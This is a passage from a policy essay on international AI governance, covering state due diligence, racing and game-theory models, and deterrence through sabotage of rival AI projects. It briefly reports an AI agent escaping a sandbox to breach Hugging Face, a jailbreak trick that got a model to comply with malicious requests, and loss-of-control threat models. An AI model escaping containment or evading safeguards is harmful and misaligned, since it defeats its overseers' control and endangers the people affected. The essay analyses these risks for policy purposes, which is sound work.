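Victims need to know who harmed them before they can hold anyone responsible. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), Hugging Face could not identify the attacker or the model behind the July intrusion until OpenAI came forward. A developer with more to hide might have kept quiet. Even when the culprit is known, it may be unclear which state is responsible, since a company can build a model in one country and run it on servers in a second for a customer in a third. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded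 Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is inherent in such supply chains and that liability laws tied to one territory are increasingly inadequate. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, adds that the complexity of the models also creates difficulties for lawyers.

Under due diligence, a state can be responsible for its own failure to supervise private developers, even though international law does not bind companies and, as Just Security notes, an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. Canada, for example, was held responsible for damage from the Trail smelter, which was privately owned.

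If Australia had brought a claim against the United States over Medicare, it could have argued that a careful government would require developers to monitor their agents and report breaches, and that no American law required this. But the claim would probably have failed because Australia's government had played down the harm.

A government would also owe foreign victims nothing if it did everything reasonable and a model still escaped. Due diligence is a duty to try, so the government would have broken no rule. The International Court of Justice did not accept that states must pay for pollution regardless of fault, unless they have agreed to this in a treaty. Tran outlines a global compensation scheme for AI harm but recognises that rivalry between states stands in its way.

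The most contested problem is harm that has not yet happened. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must act before scientists agree about the danger. They recall what Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told climate negotiators in 1991 on behalf of small islands: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Their argument starts from the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments first applied it to the environment and later to public health. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law and therefore covers the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. In their view, the state's duty to protect the right to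 life then obliges it to regulate.

It is harder to argue that the precautionary principle requires governments to act than that it allows them to. Support for such a duty comes from 2011, when judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thought in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. The climate opinion of 2025 treats precaution as a guide to interpreting other duties.

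The phrase "cost-effective" also limits the argument. Nobody can calculate whether halting AI development would be worth the cost without some idea of how likely disaster is. Cheap measures, such as reporting incidents and running dangerous tests on isolated computers, are much easier to defend as cost-effective.

### AI safety as a global public good

Economists can reach a similar conclusion without relying on law. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partners including Concordia AI in Beijing, explains that companies spend too little on safety because a developer that makes its model safer pays the full cost, while people everywhere share the benefit. Governments are also tempted to spend too little, and each may fear that a rival will put its money into military or commercial AI instead.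 Public funding and agreements between states could make up the shortfall.

The paper distinguishes AI safety, which it treats as a public good, from the tools that provide it. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a world in which AI disasters are rare, but skilled researchers and computing power are scarce, and companies can keep their testing methods secret. AI safety can therefore be a public good even if some countries cannot get the tools.

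Some advocates use the phrase for AI itself, because of what it could do for health or development. On that view, the duty is to spread the technology, which can conflict with safety, for example when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights.

A similar conflict exists within safety research, since some of it also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues sort the work roughly as follows:

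| Can be shared without passing on much capability | Hard to separate from capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Research on making advanced models pursue the goals people intend |
| Testing protocols for safety | Evaluations that themselves need a very capable AI |
| Plans for responding to incidents, and documentation standards | Improvements in reliability, which also make a model more useful |
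| Auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Ways of supervising AI that can keep up as it grows more capable |

The line is not always clear. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can be separated from capability, but they also warn that it could help people build riskier systems. Some tests are also dangerous to share, because an examiner who checks whether a model can help make a pathogen needs to know the right answers. For such cases, the paper suggests using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a method's principles while withholding sensitive details.

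Still, the easily shared column covers much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026, including access controls and the handling of early warnings. A government or company could give others better monitoring tools and incident plans without helping anyone build a stronger model.

### What China and developing countries mean by it

China uses the language of common duty more than any other leading AI power. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to work together against its risks. It also declared that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers. American restrictions on chip exports would count as such a barrier, so under Beijing's version of stewardship, Washington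 has a duty to stop withholding technology.

Safety is one of 13 points in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in Shanghai in July 2025. Others concern infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries. China has since kept to the same themes and also wants a new world AI organisation. In September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue with the United States a pathway to "global AI for good and for all" and said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

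Scientists often mean something narrower. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, leading researchers from China and the West asked governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. They were thinking mainly of catastrophe, and recommended emergency agreements and a fund for research into safety and verification. A Chinese report released in Shanghai two months earlier used almost the same phrase in its title but was largely about sharing knowledge of how to govern AI.

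Many developing countries see the duty of stewardship as inseparable from access and capacity. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that when the Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in early 2026, Uruguay called for "the fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice and impartial scientific advice.

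There are two claims here, one to capacity and one to access. Even a selfish rich country would find the claim to capacity hard to dispute, because a state cannot supervise AI without trained staff, and criminals will look for the places where nobody is watching. The claim to access is more difficult. Blomquist and colleagues report a worry that safety rules will slow down AI in poorer countries, just as developing countries once feared that emission limits would hold back their industries. They doubt that governments can ask poor countries to wait for the promised abundance of later AI. But wider access to the most capable models can also increase the risk. Offering them through a developer's servers would meet part of the demand and keep some control over misuse, but it would leave users dependent on a foreign company.

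### Objections and replies

A government that believes in catastrophic AI risk needs less altruism to do safety work than the five-state example in the first section suggests. An economist might cite that example to argue that declaring a duty changes nothing, because states will still leave the work to others. But the example assumed that an escape would do only 100 units of harm. If the harm were more than about 333 units, each state's share of the expected reduction in harm would exceed the 1 unit it gives up to do the safety work, so each would do the work even if nobody else did. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone, and Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers might be in this position for some parts of AI safety. A government may still hesitate if the safety work would also let a rival get ahead,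 which the example doesn't account for.

Governments also dislike answering to outsiders. The United States cited its sovereignty when it opposed the new panel. But the no-harm rule protects sovereignty as well as limiting it. In the Medicare breach, for example, Australia's control over its own government servers was at stake. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI creates "an interdependence that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Due diligence intrudes very little because it leaves each government to write its own laws. Foreign inspectors would intrude far more, so the sovereignty objection still largely applies to them.

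Another reason to be suspicious of the word "steward" is that nobody elected the countries and companies that might take the role. They could write safety rules that preserve their lead, as critics say the nuclear powers did. Blomquist and colleagues draw on postcolonial critics of climate policy, who argue that agreements that sound neutral can impose the same duties on every country for a problem that a few created. A better arrangement would give the people who bear the risk a say in the rules. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would commit states to reduce AI's risks, distribute its benefits, and make the largest decisions through a legitimate process.

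When the duty of stewardship extends to everyone, the main developers can easily neglect it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from national and regional rules, as countries did for nuclear and aviation safety, so that it stays clear who must do what.

Talk of common duty can be an easy way for a state to win support. China's appeals to fairness are popular with developing countries and embarrass the United States over its export restrictions. A principle can be right even when the motive for stating it is selfish, and other governments can quote China's words back to it. But words are weak evidence of what a state will do, as the Soviet record on biological weapons shows. A Chinese promise to warn other countries about accidents in its laboratories would be better evidence than another call for fairness, because China would have to give something up to keep it.

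## What does it mean to treat AI as a race, and does racing raise the risk?

In the competition frame, AI is a race, and a state is safe only while it stays ahead of its rivals. The White House openly adopted this frame in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which declares a race for "global dominance". Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also want their country to stay ahead, because they think the leader can slow down when it has to. Their critics believe racing makes a catastrophe more likely.

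### The leader sets the rules

In its AI plan, the White House expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to "set the global standards" and gain broad economic and security benefits. It compares the contest to the space race in the plan's opening, which is reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). Under the plan, the government would cut regulation, speed up construction of data centres and power supplies, and spread American systems among allies. It would also enforce export controls on chips more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan includes research on controlling AI and government tests of frontier models, but nothing in its official summary would slow American companies.

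This view has some merit. A country that builds its public services on American models also adopts American safeguards and testing methods, and changing supplier later is expensive. But governments with large markets can set rules too. The European Union's AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe, even though few of the leading developers are European.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, made an argument about military power in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He defended chip controls against people who concluded they had failed after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. He argued that models improve predictably with more computing power, and that companies spend any savings on training better ones. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost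 everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such systems. Amodei feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

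Chips matter so much in this argument because governments can control them more easily than ideas or talent. Smugglers may be able to hide $1 billion in chip purchases, but hiding $10 billion would be much harder. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. A later section covers how the controls have changed, including the chip rule of November 2026.

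### A lead as a safety margin

A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still be first, but a week's lead is too short for that. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses this reasoning to call for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In a neck-and-neck race, Anthropic expects companies to release models without enough testing and governments to avoid regulating them. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States negotiated from a position of strength.

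Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by an American government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from tighter controls on them, so its policy advice deserves some caution, but the figures show a real weakness.

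In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Amodei proposed using some of the lead over China to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI pursue the goals people intend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also wanted restrictions on chips to continue.

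Whether the American lead is large enough for a pause depends on what China would do during it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, judging by release dates. The article adds about two months for models that American companies keep in-house. If China kept developing AI at full speed, a lead of about nine months would not cover a pause of a year or more.

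But ChinaTalk doubts that it could. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, reuse methods American companies have proven, and buy training data once it gets cheaper. Without this help, they might be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. These estimates rest on little evidence, but they weaken the common assumption that every month of caution shortens the American lead by a month.

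How a country gets its lead also matters. If it speeds up its own companies, it gains a larger margin over its rival, but dangerous systems arrive sooner. Chip controls widen the gap by slowing the follower instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down and work on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States must keep its advantage over China, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". A government that won't give up any of its lead accepts the downsides of racing without gaining extra time for safety.

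### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

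A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by L and chooses safety level s, and the enmity between the teams is e.

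1. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − L. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth almost s − L.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI succeeds. Conceding is therefore worth (1 − e) × s.
3. Overtaking is the better choice if s − L is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s greater than L/e.
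4. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of L/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader tried 0.6, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, and conceding 0.3. The leader would have to cut its precautions until overtaking was no better for the second team than conceding.

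If enmity were 0.25, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. This result partly supports Anthropic, since a leader can be completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that increases one may increase the other. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would still be 0.4. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests this could happen. Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling.

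The lead in the model is over the nearest competitor, which for an American company may be another American company. Chip controls do nothing to reduce that rivalry. Amodei therefore also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, though he recognises that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

The model shows that teams can end up in great danger even when they all want to avoid disaster and calculate correctly. Its numbers are not forecasts, and nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing. The model also assumes a single winner, a disaster that hurts everybody equally, and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, which would weaken that trade-off.

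### What competitors know about each other

Governments often assume that more openness between rivals makes them safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
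| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting precautions would help it.

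However, when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, it can be safer for them to know every team's capability than only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it slightly when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 on their scale, and about 65% of the time at 6.

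More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, openness is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. If Amodei is right that computing power improves models predictably, the AI race may be fairly decisive.

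The space race fits the model. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Once Americans could see that their rival was slightly ahead, they hurried and launched their own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues give several such cases, but they selected them to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

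Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a bigger lead lowers the risk when enmity between rivals is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may use a technology before it is safe. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal, similar to the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides would keep the deal out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer.

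Secrecy may reduce the temptation to sprint, but it also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that the companies can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Real companies do hide their capabilities for a while, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see an advance only after a delay. States could try to share evidence about their precautions while revealing less about their capabilities.

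### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Two models from game theory describe what a state might want if it could count on its rival's restraint. In each table, the first number is what State A gets and the second what State B gets.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best outcome for the racer:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

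Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if neither raced. The five-state example in the first section had the same structure. A promise not to race does not help, because each state would break it even if it fully trusted the other. The states need outside penalties or rewards, like the trade restrictions and payments in the ozone agreement.

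The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 4 to 2:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will too. Two states that both want to avoid a race can still end up in one because neither trusts the other, but reliable information about what the other is doing could be enough to stop them.

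Whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may depend on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if disaster follows. A state that puts the chance of disaster at 20% values racing alone at 4, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that puts the chance at 60% values it at 2, so it is in a stag hunt. The game changes at 40%, where racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint. Evidence of danger can therefore make cooperation easier even if governments are entirely selfish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

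The rivals may also judge the dangers and benefits of AI differently. If Washington thinks the danger is small and Beijing thinks it is large, or the other way round, the more worried state will still race because it expects the other to. A government that expects great benefits and little danger from AI might prefer that both sides race. It would see no dilemma and have no interest in an offer of mutual restraint.

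Outsiders can't see these payoffs, but they can look for signs of them:

- **How a state behaves when its rival holds back.** The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma, unless Soviet leaders doubted that the Americans had really stopped.
- **Whether it lets others check on it.** In a stag hunt, a state gains by proving its own restraint, so it should be willing to pay something to be believed. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wants to watch its rival and stay hidden.
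- **What its officials say about the danger in private.** Public warnings may be meant for voters or rivals. Budgets and internal assessments show better whether a government expects to suffer from its own recklessness.

The evidence so far is mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, but somebody in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same and keep racing. Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, without waiting for its competitors, is stronger evidence because Anthropic gives something up by doing so. Trump believes that the United States is ahead but refuses to slow down, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma or a belief that the danger is small. None of this shows what Beijing would do if it were confident of American restraint.

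Cooperation is also easier when states expect to face the same choice year after year, because each can restrain itself for as long as the other does. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, but not if one victory decides the contest for good. Anthropic writes that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. An ongoing contest would leave more room for cooperation, but this view fits poorly with Amodei's hope that a temporary lead could become a lasting one.

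### Critics of the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can start a real one by making rivals suspicious and discouraging careful debate. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety. Victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands. A later section describes experiments on whether race rhetoric changes what people support.

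Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate other countries, and warned that Americans who acted on this belief could make it come true. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when air force analysts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about them. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

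The evidence on China shows that it wants to compete in AI, but not that it is seeking a decisive victory. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese companies as concentrating on efficient models that are cheap to run, which does not look like a race to superintelligence. But it attributes this partly to their shortage of chips, and says they are trying to keep pace with American laboratories. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has invested in AI and chips. A secret project aimed at decisive victory would be hard to rule out.

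Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations panel, maintains that the race is a choice. But the two rivals would have to stop together, because one that stops alone may lose. Even critics such as Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agree that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. The United States could still slow down considerably on its own if ChinaTalk's estimates are roughly right, so Bengio's point would hold for the speed of the race even if neither country can quit by itself.

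Bauschard also questions what the winner would gain. A lead in the best models does not automatically produce military power, which depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies as well. If AI became so powerful that none of those mattered, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly doubt that the first country to build AI with general human-level abilities could dominate the others. They add that fear of domination by a rival is as good a reason to seek an agreement as to race, since an agreement could also prevent that domination.

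Supporters of the race can answer that an agreement protects nobody if a rival cheats, while a lead offers some protection even then. This is their best argument, though it weakens as states get better at checking on each other. But a lead doesn't protect a country from losing control of its own systems, and racing makes that danger worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy, makes joint safety research much harder, and could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse.

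Some of the policies can be supported without the rhetoric. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, backs export controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but does not think that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. But Beijing judges the controls as well as the words. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A government that wants the lead only as a safety margin would therefore need to show its rival how it intends to use the extra time, for example by announcing in advance which test results would make it pause.

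## Can states keep each other's AI in check by deterrence?

Instead of trying to stay ahead, a state that fears its rival's AI could threaten to wreck it. Deterrence means discouraging an action by attaching a bad consequence to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. MIRI is an American organisation that considers superhuman AI too dangerous to build at present. Denial means convincing the other side that the action will probably fail. Governments do this when they arm an ally, because an invader then has less chance of winning. Punishment means convincing the other side that even success would leave it worse off, as when governments threaten an invader with sanctions.

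### Why mutual assured destruction was stable

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. It was deterrence by punishment, and it depended on weapons that would survive to strike back, such as missiles on submarines. Neither side could save its cities by striking first or needed to fire quickly for fear of losing its weapons.

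*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this reasoning into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Success is worth V to the attacker, retaliation would cost it D, and the strike itself costs I. Striking first pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If a first strike has a 90% chance of working, it is worthwhile when success is worth more than about 122. At a 10% chance, success must be worth more than 9,100. By making a first strike less likely to work, submarines made it unattractive even to a very hostile government.

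Both superpowers looked for ways out of this position. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that they toyed with weapons suited to a first strike, though he thinks their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy.

In the same formal model, there is no such protection in a race to build AI with general human-level abilities. If the winner controlled its AI, it would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not punish it afterwards. If the winner lost control, both would face ruin. Waiting is therefore unsafe in this race, unlike under mutual assured destruction. This result depends heavily on the assumption that winning brings total dominance.

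### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a state cannot retaliate after losing the race, it might try to stop its rival before the rival wins. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on this idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence would expect them to sabotage its project, so none would try. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three predicted that this would become "the default regime" once governments noticed the danger.

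Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it might develop weapons that nobody could match, and might even overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the rival could not control it, the AI itself could endanger everyone. The paper's most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. Like Amodei, Hendrycks and Khoja think a short lead could then become a lasting one, and they doubt that promises would reassure anyone. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American assurance that a superintelligence was for peaceful use.

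Some scholars doubt that even a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects countermeasures to stop any attempt to disarm a nuclear power. A government that did not share his confidence could still act on the fear of being disarmed.

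Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It might then secretly interfere with a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and later strike data centres or their power supplies. Further escalation would mean attacking targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the rival a warning and a chance to stop.

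Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, while debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused regional outages. Iran also threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but did not attack it. The episode shows that cheap drones can reach very expensive computers, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if one nuclear power bombed another's data centres.

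MIRI drew up seven conditions for successful deterrence, which come down to roughly these:

- **A known threshold.** Both sides understand which activity will bring an attack, and the rival cannot get what it wants without crossing that line.
- **Visibility.** The state making the threat can tell when its rival has crossed the line.
- **Means.** It is able to carry out the attack.
- **A credible threat.** The rival believes that the state would accept the consequences of attacking, and expects to lose more than it could gain.

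The rival must also weigh costs and benefits at all, though it need not do so perfectly.

### When would sabotage be worth it?

Suppose State A is watching a rival's project. If A attacked, it would lose 20 units and have a 60% chance of stopping the project. If the project succeeded, A would lose 100 units.

If A puts the project's chance of success at 30%, the attack prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 units. That is less than the 20 units A would lose by attacking, so A should leave the project alone. If A puts the chance at 40%, the attack prevents an expected loss of 24 units, so A should attack. Attacking and holding off are equally good for A when the chance is one in three.

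A's analysts would therefore have to tell 30% from 40% in a foreign laboratory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two competent analysts could easily disagree by ten points. The rival also doesn't know A's estimate, so it can't tell how far it can safely go.

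The break-even point also depends on other estimates. If the attack also carried a 1% chance of a war in which A would lose 1,000, A's expected loss from attacking would rise from 20 to 30. The table gives the lowest chance of the project succeeding at which A could expect to gain from an attack.

| Chance that the attack works | No risk of war | 1% risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 50% |
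| 40% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 100% | Never |

At a 5% risk of war, the expected loss would be 70, and even an attack with a 60% chance of succeeding would never be worthwhile.

A threat can be worth carrying out and still fail to deter. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of success, values success at 100 and must spend another 10 to finish. It expects to gain 30 if nobody interferes. If the rival is certain that A will attack, it puts its chance of success at 16%, but it still expects to gain 6 and carries on. An attack that worked 80% of the time would cut the chance to 8%, and the rival would do better to give up.

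Hendrycks and Khoja quote a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which argues that a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful. A state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack.

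### Where is the threshold?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large fleet of AI systems that designs its successors without human help. MIRI considers this far too late. A project that has reached that stage may be close to superintelligence, so other states would have very little time to notice, decide and act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections such a process takes months or years to produce a superintelligence. If it proved faster, states could agree on an earlier line.

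There may also be no identifiable moment when developers cross the line. AI does a little more of the research each year, and a government could let this continue in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a developer can reach a dangerous ability without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that, with AI coding tools, such a process may already be in its early stages.

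Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a threshold has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", but nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable". States could start with a vague threshold and clarify it in talks. A first act of minor sabotage would also show where the threshold was.

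This is a fair answer to the demand for exact numbers, but a vague threshold is easier to enforce when the event is obvious. Everybody would notice if the power grid failed, while outsiders might not notice that a laboratory had handed its research over to AI.

Deterrence also depends on how fast AI progresses. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney observes that China might miss a very fast American breakthrough, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM fits best if the process takes months to years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack, and there would be less to fear.

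### Hidden, dispersed and hardened computing

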